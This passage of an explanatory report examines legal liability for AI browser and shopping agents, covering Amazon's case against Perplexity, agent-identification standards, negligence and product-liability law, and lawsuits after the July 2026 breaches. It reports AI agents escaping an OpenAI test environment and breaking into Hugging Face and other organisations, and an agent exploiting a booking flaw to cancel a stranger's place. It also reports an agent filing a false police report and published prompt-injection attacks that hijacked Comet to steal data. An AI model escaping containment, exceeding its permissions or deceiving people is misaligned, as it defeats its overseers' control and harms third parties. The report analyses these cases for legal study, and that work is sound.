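Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000.

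On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agents out of Amazon's systems until the case was over. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, even if Perplexity's customers had given theirs. Her ruling followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that decision, a site can shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with that company, and a company that carries on after a demand to stop is breaking the law.

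Kieran McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, objected that the judge hadn't considered whether an agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant using the customer's password. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

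On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. They held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon with the Assistant's help. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they relied on a Supreme Court ruling that access means entering a computer system. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" enters one without authorisation, which means a person, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool. They also worried that ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for letting an agent into their own accounts.

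Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court again turned Amazon down, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only the temporary order, so the August ruling sent the lawsuit itself back to the lower court.

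### Why the agent's design mattered

The Ninth Circuit's decision depended on which computers connect to Amazon's servers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the user's browser fetches a page from Amazon, and Perplexity's Assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers. Those servers reply with instructions for using the page. The Assistant follows the instructions in the user's browser, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

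In the Facebook case, by contrast, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's computer. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges drew this distinction. They also observed that the 2016 decision was mostly about authorisation and hardly examined access.

Claude in Chrome, like Comet's Assistant, works in the user's own browser. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on remote machines, so its requests to a site don't come from the user's device. The judges left open whether a company that runs its agent this way is itself accessing the site, and Cooley warned that such agents carry more legal risk.

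The ruling gives developers the most protection when their agents run on a customer's laptop, but websites usually find traffic from a laptop harder to recognise than traffic from a developer's servers.

Educated Guesswork doubts that the location of the computers should matter so much. Amazon's lawyer had argued that the Assistant stops working without its connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be the only one accessing the site. But Perplexity could install a less powerful model on the user's computer, and Amazon would presumably object just as much. And if a company routed its own requests through a stranger's computer, most engineers would still say the company was visiting the site. A better test is who decides what the agent does, although it doesn't always give a clear answer. In the earlier T-shirt example, the user decided to buy shirts, but the model decided to buy 100.

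### The risk to users

Amazon still has other legal options. WSGR Data Advisor lists trespass, interference with business relationships, and copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, pointed out in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the judges also noted Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service for users.

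Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). A customer who sends an agent that doesn't identify itself into her account may therefore be breaking her own contract with Amazon.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit took hiQ's side on the anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

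A site that can't stop the developer might act against its own customers instead. HaystackID reported that Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt expects demand letters and lawsuits against users, and that he compares them to the recording industry's past campaign against its customers. A shop has good commercial reasons not to sue its customers, and closing an account is much cheaper. But the ruling that protects a user's choice of software also treats the user as the person who accessed the site.

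The user would have difficulty defending herself. The developer's terms probably make her responsible for what the agent did and limit what she can recover. HaystackID points out that part of the record of the agent's actions may be on the developer's servers, and she may need a subpoena to get it. She may not have known that the agent was unlabelled, because Perplexity chose Comet's user-agent string.

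### Whether a site should be able to refuse

Amazon argues that agents cost it money even when they buy something. Its engineers had to separate Comet's traffic from that of human customers, and then do it again after Perplexity evaded Amazon's block. Agents also distort its advertising data. Advertisers pay for ads that people see, so Amazon has to identify the ads that only an agent loaded and avoid charging for them.

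Amazon also complained about security. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, its lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), cited published attacks that hijacked Comet to steal data, and argued that Amazon couldn't manage such risks if Perplexity disguised the agent. A label could help, since a shop that knew an agent had ordered 100 T-shirts could ask the customer to confirm before printing them. But Amazon gave the judges little evidence that Comet had caused such harm. HaystackID reported that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks, and the judges expected customers to blame the Assistant, not Amazon, for a worse shopping experience.

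Amazon also compared Comet to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison more clearly supports a duty to identify the agent than a right to exclude it, because a delivery app is a business that stands between the restaurant and the diner, while Comet's user remains Amazon's own customer.

Perplexity replies that the agent is the user's tool. Its appeal brief, quoted in PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, compared a Comet user to someone who visits Amazon with Apple's browser, Safari. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, added that large companies often use the anti-hacking law to intimidate developers of helpful tools.

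Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting to eliminate a competitor to its own AI agents, according to RetailWire. Agents could threaten Amazon's advertising business, which earned $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, because they can ignore sponsored products. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, but this conflict of interest is a reason not to let it alone decide which agents are dangerous.

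Educated Guesswork warns that a site could use the same argument to forbid ad blockers in its terms, then sue any browser maker that helps users get around the ban. This is a serious objection to giving sites control over their visitors' software. The case for a label is somewhat stronger for agents, though, because an agent can place an order that the shop has to fulfil or cancel, while an ad blocker only changes what the user sees.

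Many shops don't share Amazon's position. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* suggests that smaller ones may welcome agents that bring in sales. Small shops that don't want agents are less able than Amazon to keep them out, because they are unlikely to have engineers who can identify an unlabelled agent or lawyers who can spend a year in court.

### How agents can identify themselves

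Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, offers a more reliable label than the user-agent string. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The developer creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the other key, which the developer keeps secret, and includes the web address.
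3. The site fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.

An impostor can copy a user-agent string but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Someone could still intercept a signed request and send it again, so signatures expire. An OpenAI request reproduced in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* was valid for one hour.

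Once a site has checked the signature, it can allow, limit or block everything from that developer's address. But a valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the key. It doesn't show who the user is, whether the agent is safe or whether anyone authorised the purchase.

Several large companies had begun to use the system by 2026. The bot-detection company CHEQ reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests and that Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, announced in May that it would give signed agents higher request limits. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that Google signs only some of its agent's requests. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, is working on the system with OpenAI and Amazon's AgentCore. Akamai says that Visa and Mastercard have projects with the same goal.

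Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed the system for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A site can block an agent that signs, but it can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is an agent, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. If sites use signatures mainly to keep agents out, developers will have a reason to stop signing. Shopify encourages signing by setting higher limits for agents that sign.

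### Recipients of emails, calls and messages

Anyone who knows a person's email address or phone number can try to contact them. Spam filters can stop a lot of bulk mail, but they are less likely to catch messages that an agent writes individually and sends from its user's account.

US law on spam does little about such messages. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows businesses to send advertising by email without asking first. They must identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and stop within ten business days if the recipient objects. The thirty kitchen fitters in the earlier example received enquiries from a possible customer, not advertisements, so the Act gives them no right to make the enquiries stop. Even people who receive illegal spam generally can't sue under the Act, because Congress left enforcement to regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers.

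In the EU and the UK, a business usually needs consent before it sends marketing emails to individuals. This rule would restrict a user whose agent advertised her business to strangers, but it wouldn't cover a request for a quote, which isn't marketing.

Recipients of phone calls have more protection. Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a caller generally needs prior consent to call a mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission declared in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 for deliberate violations. If an agent phoned thirty fitters on their mobiles without their consent, the calls could cost $15,000, while thirty emails would cost nothing.

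That protection has gaps. A fitter who advertises a mobile number for enquiries has arguably consented to the call, and the rule mostly doesn't cover business landlines. A court would also have to decide whether the user or the developer made the call, much as the Ninth Circuit had to decide who accessed Amazon. The rule doesn't cover text messages, because they have no voice. The Act's separate rule on automatic dialling probably doesn't apply to an agent that texts numbers it has looked up, because the Supreme Court limited that rule in 2021 to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator.

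Disclosure laws could at least help recipients decide how much time to spend on a reply. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule probably covers an agent that negotiates with a fitter over several emails, but it is less clear whether it covers a single message sent under the user's name.

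US disclosure laws are narrower. California prohibits using a bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so its law doesn't cover an honest enquiry, even if the agent never identifies itself. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. That rule doesn't cover the fitter's case, where the consumer is the one using the agent.

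Even if every agent identified itself, the fitter would have to refuse each user separately. Blocking one customer's address would not stop the next customer's agent, and he would have to read each enquiry before he knew whom to block.

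## Who pays when an agent harms a third party

A third party who couldn't keep an agent out can still demand compensation if it harms her. She never accepted the developer's terms, so they don't limit her claim, but she needs a law that gives her one. Agents often cause strangers to lose money or privacy without injuring anyone or damaging property, and accident law protects people least against such losses.

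Andrew Bird's agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list, and the stranger would struggle even to put a figure on the loss. Suppose instead that a woman in California has paid $300 for a weekend course, which is now full. Another person asks a preview agent to get him in, and the agent finds a flaw in the booking software and cancels her place. The organiser refunds the $300, but she has already spent $200 on a flight she can't cancel.

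Her simplest claim is against the organiser, which promised her a place and gave it to someone else. If its terms limit her to a refund, she has to recover the $200 from the user or the developer.

### Negligence

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this rule when it examined a bill on harm caused by AI. According to a California Legislature analysis of the same bill, an injured person would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

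The user never told the agent to cancel anything. She could still argue that he was careless, because a place on a full course comes free only if somebody loses one, and he didn't check how the agent meant to get it. To show that the developer was careless, she would need to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, such as requiring approval before the agent cancels a booking. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Axios noted that norms for safe AI development are still emerging, so courts have few industry standards to guide them.

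Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, though the developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a flaw in one organiser's booking software. Foreseeability became much easier to show after newspapers reported Bird's case in August 2026.

Causation is harder to prove, because the user's wording, the model, the software around it and the organiser's flawed website all contributed. Repeating the task may not reproduce the cancellation, since a model can respond differently to the same request. The best evidence is the record of what the agent did, which the user or the developer holds. The person harmed may not know that an agent was involved. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. That helps less with a cancelled booking,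 because a person could have cancelled it too.

Even if she proves all this, she will probably lose, because her loss is purely financial. US courts generally don't compensate such losses in negligence cases, partly because one mistake can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. In 1979 it had made an exception for a restaurant that lost trade because a contractor finished renovating its premises late. The restaurant hadn't hired the contractor, but the work was plainly meant to affect it. The woman could argue that the agent's action was likewise aimed at her booking, but the developer would answer that it built a general tool and didn't know about her.

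### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The rule applies to the user as well as the developer, so neither could escape the woman's claim by saying the agent had decided to cancel her booking on its own. But it doesn't give her a new claim, so she still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The section also expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The developer could blame the user's vague request or the organiser's software.

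Judges will also have to distinguish the banned argument that the agent acted by itself from the argument that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing this, which is still allowed and may be a defence. A developer's lawyer will try to present the first argument as the second.

### Product liability in the United States

Someone injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. California extended this right to bystanders in 1969, after a faulty car swerved into another vehicle. The state's Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect the product and choose a better one. The same reasoning applies to third parties harmed by a preview agent.

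She would first have to persuade a court that an agent is a product. US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. She would then have to show that the agent was defective. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the developer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That would help her a lot, because the developer has the data on how often its agent goes wrong.

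But this branch of the law also excludes purely financial losses, so she couldn't use it to recover the cost of her flight. If the agent had cancelled a medical appointment and her illness had got worse as a result, she could claim under both negligence and product liability.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Agents launched earlier stay under the old rules, though a substantial update after that date probably brings them under the new ones.

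A person claiming under the directive has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, judges should take into account the product's ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements.

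The directive also makes proof easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer's control of the logs would therefore be less of an obstacle than in California.

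These advantages apply only to certain kinds of damage. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately. Only individuals can claim, not companies. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves.

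| What a third party loses because of an agent | EU directive | Negligence in California |
|---|---|---|
| $200 flight, after the agent cancels a course booking | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Health, after the agent cancels a medical appointment | Covered | Covered |
| Family photos, which the agent deletes from a shared folder | Covered | Unclear, because courts disagree about whether lost data is damaged property |
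| A company's customer records | Not covered | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Privacy, after the agent forwards a confidential email | Not covered, though data protection law may help | Unclear, though privacy laws may help |

"Covered" means only that the law can compensate the loss. The victim still has to prove everything else.

The agent corrupted the organiser's booking record, which also counts as data, but the organiser used that record for business. The woman therefore can't use the rule on lost data to avoid the exclusion of financial loss.

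The directive makes no exception for previews. It applies when a company supplies a product in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. An internal test in California probably falls outside it, since the developer hasn't yet placed the model on the market. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt, so people harmed by an OpenClaw agent may have no claim against anyone who wrote the program.

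In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove negligence. If a claimant had shown that a developer was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced what the AI did, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the AI's action. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on each country's own law. The woman would have a better chance of recovering her $200 in France, where the general rule on fault covers financial loss, than in Germany, where it usually doesn't.

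### The law of principal and agent

An employer generally has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the user had sent a human assistant to get him onto the course, and the assistant had tricked the organiser into cancelling the woman's place, she could probably have sued the user.

She could even have claimed her $200. A person who deliberately disrupts someone else's contract is liable for the resulting financial loss, even without injury or damaged property. But somebody must have known about the contract and either meant to disrupt it or been practically certain of doing so. The human assistant knew, and the law would make the employer pay for what the assistant did. With the AI agent, neither the user nor the developer knew, and US law doesn't recognise software as an agent that can itself commit a wrong,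 even if the product is called an "agent".

Legislatures or courts could change this by treating what an AI agent does as the act of the person behind it, as Schneier proposes. They would then have to decide who that person is. The user set the goal and gets the place on the course, but the developer trained the agent, can change it overnight and may be the only one who can see what it is doing. Making only the user liable would leave the developer with little reason to prevent such cancellations, while making only the developer liable would leave users with little reason to ask how the agent found a place on a full course. Making both liable and letting the court divide the damages between them would avoid this problem but make lawsuits longer.

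CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner to make agents act like fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has to put the client's interests first. This would protect users, but a stronger duty to its user doesn't make an agent treat third parties any better. Its designers might need to add a separate duty not to harm them.

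### Strict liability for dangerous activities

For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, whoever carries them out is liable for the resulting harm, however careful they were. US courts usually apply this rule only if the activity creates a high risk of physical harm that reasonable care can't remove, and if it isn't in common use. Using an agent to book a course doesn't create that kind of risk, and browser agents may soon be in common use. An agent that can break into the computers of a hospital or a power company comes closer to meeting these conditions.

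Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Most third parties in the United States would then have to prove negligence, unless legislators change the law.

### Whether a preview label helps the developer

When an agent harms its own user, a warning can help the developer's defence, because the user read it and went ahead. The woman who lost her place on the course never saw the warning and could not have acted on it. Even in Europe, where courts consider how a manufacturer presented its product, the recitals to the EU's product liability directive state that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe.

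The same warning can count against the developer, because calling a product experimental and listing what may go wrong makes it difficult to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. A third party's lawyer could quote OpenAI's warning about harm to "the user or others" to show that the company had considered the risk to third parties. European law excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer that described the defect in its launch post can't use that defence.

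California has used a developer's warnings in court as evidence that harm was foreseeable. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The case is about an internal test, but the argument works at least as well against a public preview.

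Foreseeing a risk isn't negligent in itself, though. Surgeons foresee that some operations will go wrong. A developer could present its preview as evidence of care if it admitted a small group, watched their sessions closely and fixed faults before letting in more users. Without those measures, calling the release a preview would be weak evidence of care.

Developers would gain little legal protection by no longer publishing warnings, even if courts use those warnings as evidence. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and researchers have written about prompt injection for years. A developer that gave no warning would also lose its best defence against claims by its own users.

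### Lawsuits and investigations after the July 2026 breaches

Courts may answer some of these questions in cases about the breaches that began in OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, hadn't sued by the autumn. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had instead asked OpenAI for the complete record of what the agents did, for researchers to study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. OpenAI hadn't agreed to either request.

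The demand for computing power depends partly on how one describes the event. Delangue calls it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, which would make it a new problem for the whole field. Security researchers blamed OpenAI for not properly sealing off its test environment. Delangue's description better supports a request for a fund, but the researchers' would be more useful in a negligence case because it identifies a precaution OpenAI could have taken.

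On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

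AB 316 doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted "knowingly", so it matters when the warning signs appeared. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a software tool inside the test environment, and that they took control of the tool a month later. It also alleges that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and that the agents began entering Hugging Face's systems within days. If that is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to claim that it was surprised. A court could still decide that a company that carelessly ignores an escape hasn't knowingly caused a break-in.

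LASST must also show that it suffered a loss itself, because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action.

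The state has a stronger position because an attorney general doesn't have to show a personal loss. After an investigation that began in September, California sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on 16 November. It alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a whole community. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, addresses and dates of birth. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for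 a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a violation. If a million Californians had each received one, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models, which could cost more than the penalties.

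Four nonprofits name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November. Their examples include a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Pennsylvania also joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, pleading negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

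None of the suits over the breaches seeks damages for the organisations the agents broke into. LASST and the four nonprofits want court orders, and the penalties California seeks would not go to the victims. These cases may make internal tests safer, but they won't establish what a developer owes to someone like the woman with the $200 flight.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. This is a sensible warning for investors, who can sell their shares or ask for a lower price, but third parties face the same legal uncertainty without either option.

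### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts have doubts about this approach. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a human could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If Weil is right, relying on existing liability law leaves a gap when agents act most independently.

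Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed to close part of that gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). People who run agents would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Companies that make agents would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

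For developers, this is close to a negligence rule with prison as a possible penalty. It would be easier to apply to the breaches than existing law, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted the agent to break in. It would help less with ordinary mistakes that involve no hacking, such as an email to the wrong person. The woman's case might qualify, since the agent exploited a security flaw. But her $200 loss is far below the $5,000 that existing law usually requires, so the bill would have to change that requirement too.

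Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would go further by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Hawley also wants AI developers to face product liability standards, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's calls for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

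### How liability affects a developer's precautions

Suppose that a precaution costs the developer $2 per user and prevents $3 of expected harm to strangers. The precaution is worth taking because it saves a dollar more than it costs. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would take it.

Now suppose that only one victim in five can find out which agent caused the harm. The precaution then saves the developer only $0.60 in expected liability, so a developer that cares only about its costs won't spend $2 on it. If q is the share of victims who can trace the agent, the developer takes the precaution only when

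q × $3 > $2, so q must be more than two thirds.

Neither strict liability nor negligence solves this problem. Suppose the expected harm is $5 per user without the precaution and $2 with it. Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm that victims can trace. Under negligence, if courts judge correctly, it pays only for the $3 it should have prevented, and owes nothing once it takes the precaution. (All the figures are invented.)

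| Rule | Victims who can trace the agent | Developer's cost without the precaution | Developer's cost with it | Takes the precaution? | Loss left with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All | $5.00 | $4.00 | Yes | $0 |
| Negligence | All | $3.00 | $2.00 | Yes | $2.00 |
| Strict liability | One in five | $1.00 | $2.40 | No | $4.00 |
| Negligence | One in five | $0.60 | $2.00 | No | $4.40 |

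When everyone can trace the agent, negligence and strict liability both lead to the precaution and differ only in who bears the remaining $2. When few people can, strangers lose most of the $5 under either rule. A law that helped victims identify agents could therefore protect them more than a switch from negligence to strict liability.

Excluding financial loss has the same effect as poor tracing. If every victim could trace the agent but courts compensated only half of the harm, the precaution would save the developer $1.50, so the developer still wouldn't spend $2 on it. Many victims with small losses also don't sue. The woman could take the developer to small claims court for her $200, but finding the right defendant and proving what the agent did might take more time than the money is worth to her.

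Courts could make up for poor tracing by multiplying the damages. If the one victim in five who finds the developer received five times her loss, the precaution would again save $3. But judges would have to guess how many victims never came forward, and one person would receive compensation for the losses of four others.

### The dispute over strict liability

People who favour strict liability for harm to third parties can point out that reasonable care doesn't prevent all such harm. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, makes this the central issue in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties, he writes, companies and users have to ask whether negligence is an adequate framework. In the table, strangers bear $2 of harm per user under negligence even when the developer is careful. The developer earns revenue from each user and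 could add the $2 to the price, while the strangers earn nothing from the product.

Strict liability also affects how much people use an agent. If a subscription costs $2 more because the price covers the cost of harm to strangers, people who get less than $2 of benefit from the riskier features will give them up, which is the right result. A negligence rule doesn't have this effect, because a developer that takes every reasonable precaution can triple the number of sessions, and so the harm, without paying any damages.

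It would also spare victims from having to prove what a reasonable AI company does. That proof would require expert witnesses to examine the developer's training and monitoring, most of which is secret. Victims would still have to prove that the agent caused their loss.

One argument for negligence is that harm from an agent seldom has a single cause. A strictly liable developer might have to pay for a user's reckless request or a website's poor security, even when the user or the website could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Courts can reduce this problem by dividing the cost among the parties, but developers would still have reason to avoid useful tasks where other people's mistakes could cost them money. A developer also doesn't capture all the benefits of its agent. If an agent helps a disabled person book appointments without relying on relatives, the relatives gain too but don't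 pay the developer. A developer that has to pay for every harm but isn't rewarded for every benefit could offer too little.

Calo told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. When the standard of care is clear, developers have a reason to meet it, because doing so protects them from liability. Under strict liability, taking care only reduces the number of claims they face. But a negligence standard becomes clear only after courts have decided enough cases, and few people harmed by agents are likely to sue.

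Small developers pose a problem for either rule, especially strict liability. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per user per year of causing a $5 million loss, an expected harm of $5 per user per year. A company with ten million users should expect about ten such losses a year and can budget $50 million for them. A company with 1,000 users has expected losses of only $5,000 a year, but each year it has about a one-in-1,000 chance of facing a claim that would bankrupt it.

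Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive. If the small company owns only $200,000, it can lose no more than that, so its expected liability falls from $5,000 a year to about $200. It would have little reason to pay for safety, and a victim would recover at most 4% of the loss. Strict liability without insurance could therefore favour reckless companies with no assets over careful companies that have them.

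Insurance would turn the small company's one-in-1,000 risk of ruin into an annual premium of somewhat more than $5,000, and it would give the victim someone who can pay. An insurer could also charge less for an agent that asks before it cancels bookings, which would reward precautions even if few victims sued. To set premiums, insurers need to know how often agents cause harm, and nobody has reliable rates. Insurers also need claims to be largely independent, but one malicious email that hijacks thousands of agents would produce thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a small developer can't assume that its ordinary business policy will pay.

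A legislature could set different rules for different agents and harms. It could make large developers strictly liable when one of their agents injures third parties, deletes their data or breaks into their systems, and keep negligence for cases in which a user or website contributed most to the harm. It could also require small developers to carry insurance before they let an agent act in other people's accounts. That requirement would keep some hobbyists from building the riskiest kinds of agent, but they could still build agents that draft an email and let a person decide whether to send it.

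The argument for strict liability is stronger for previews than for finished products. By calling an agent a preview, the developer acknowledges that the agent's safeguards are incomplete and that it expects to learn from failures. The developer keeps those lessons and can use them in every later version. If the agent causes a stranger to lose $200, the developer could treat the loss as a research cost, like the fees it already pays red-teamers. Under negligence law, she would bear the loss whenever the developer had been reasonably careful. At present, she would probably bear it even if the developer had been careless, because the loss is purely financial.

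## How previews compare with research on human subjects

Liability law decides who pays after an agent has harmed someone. Researchers who study people normally need a committee's approval before they begin, as well as the consent of the people they study. A developer that releases a "research preview" also exposes people to risk partly in order to learn, but it needs no committee's approval and seeks consent only from its users.

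### What researchers have to do

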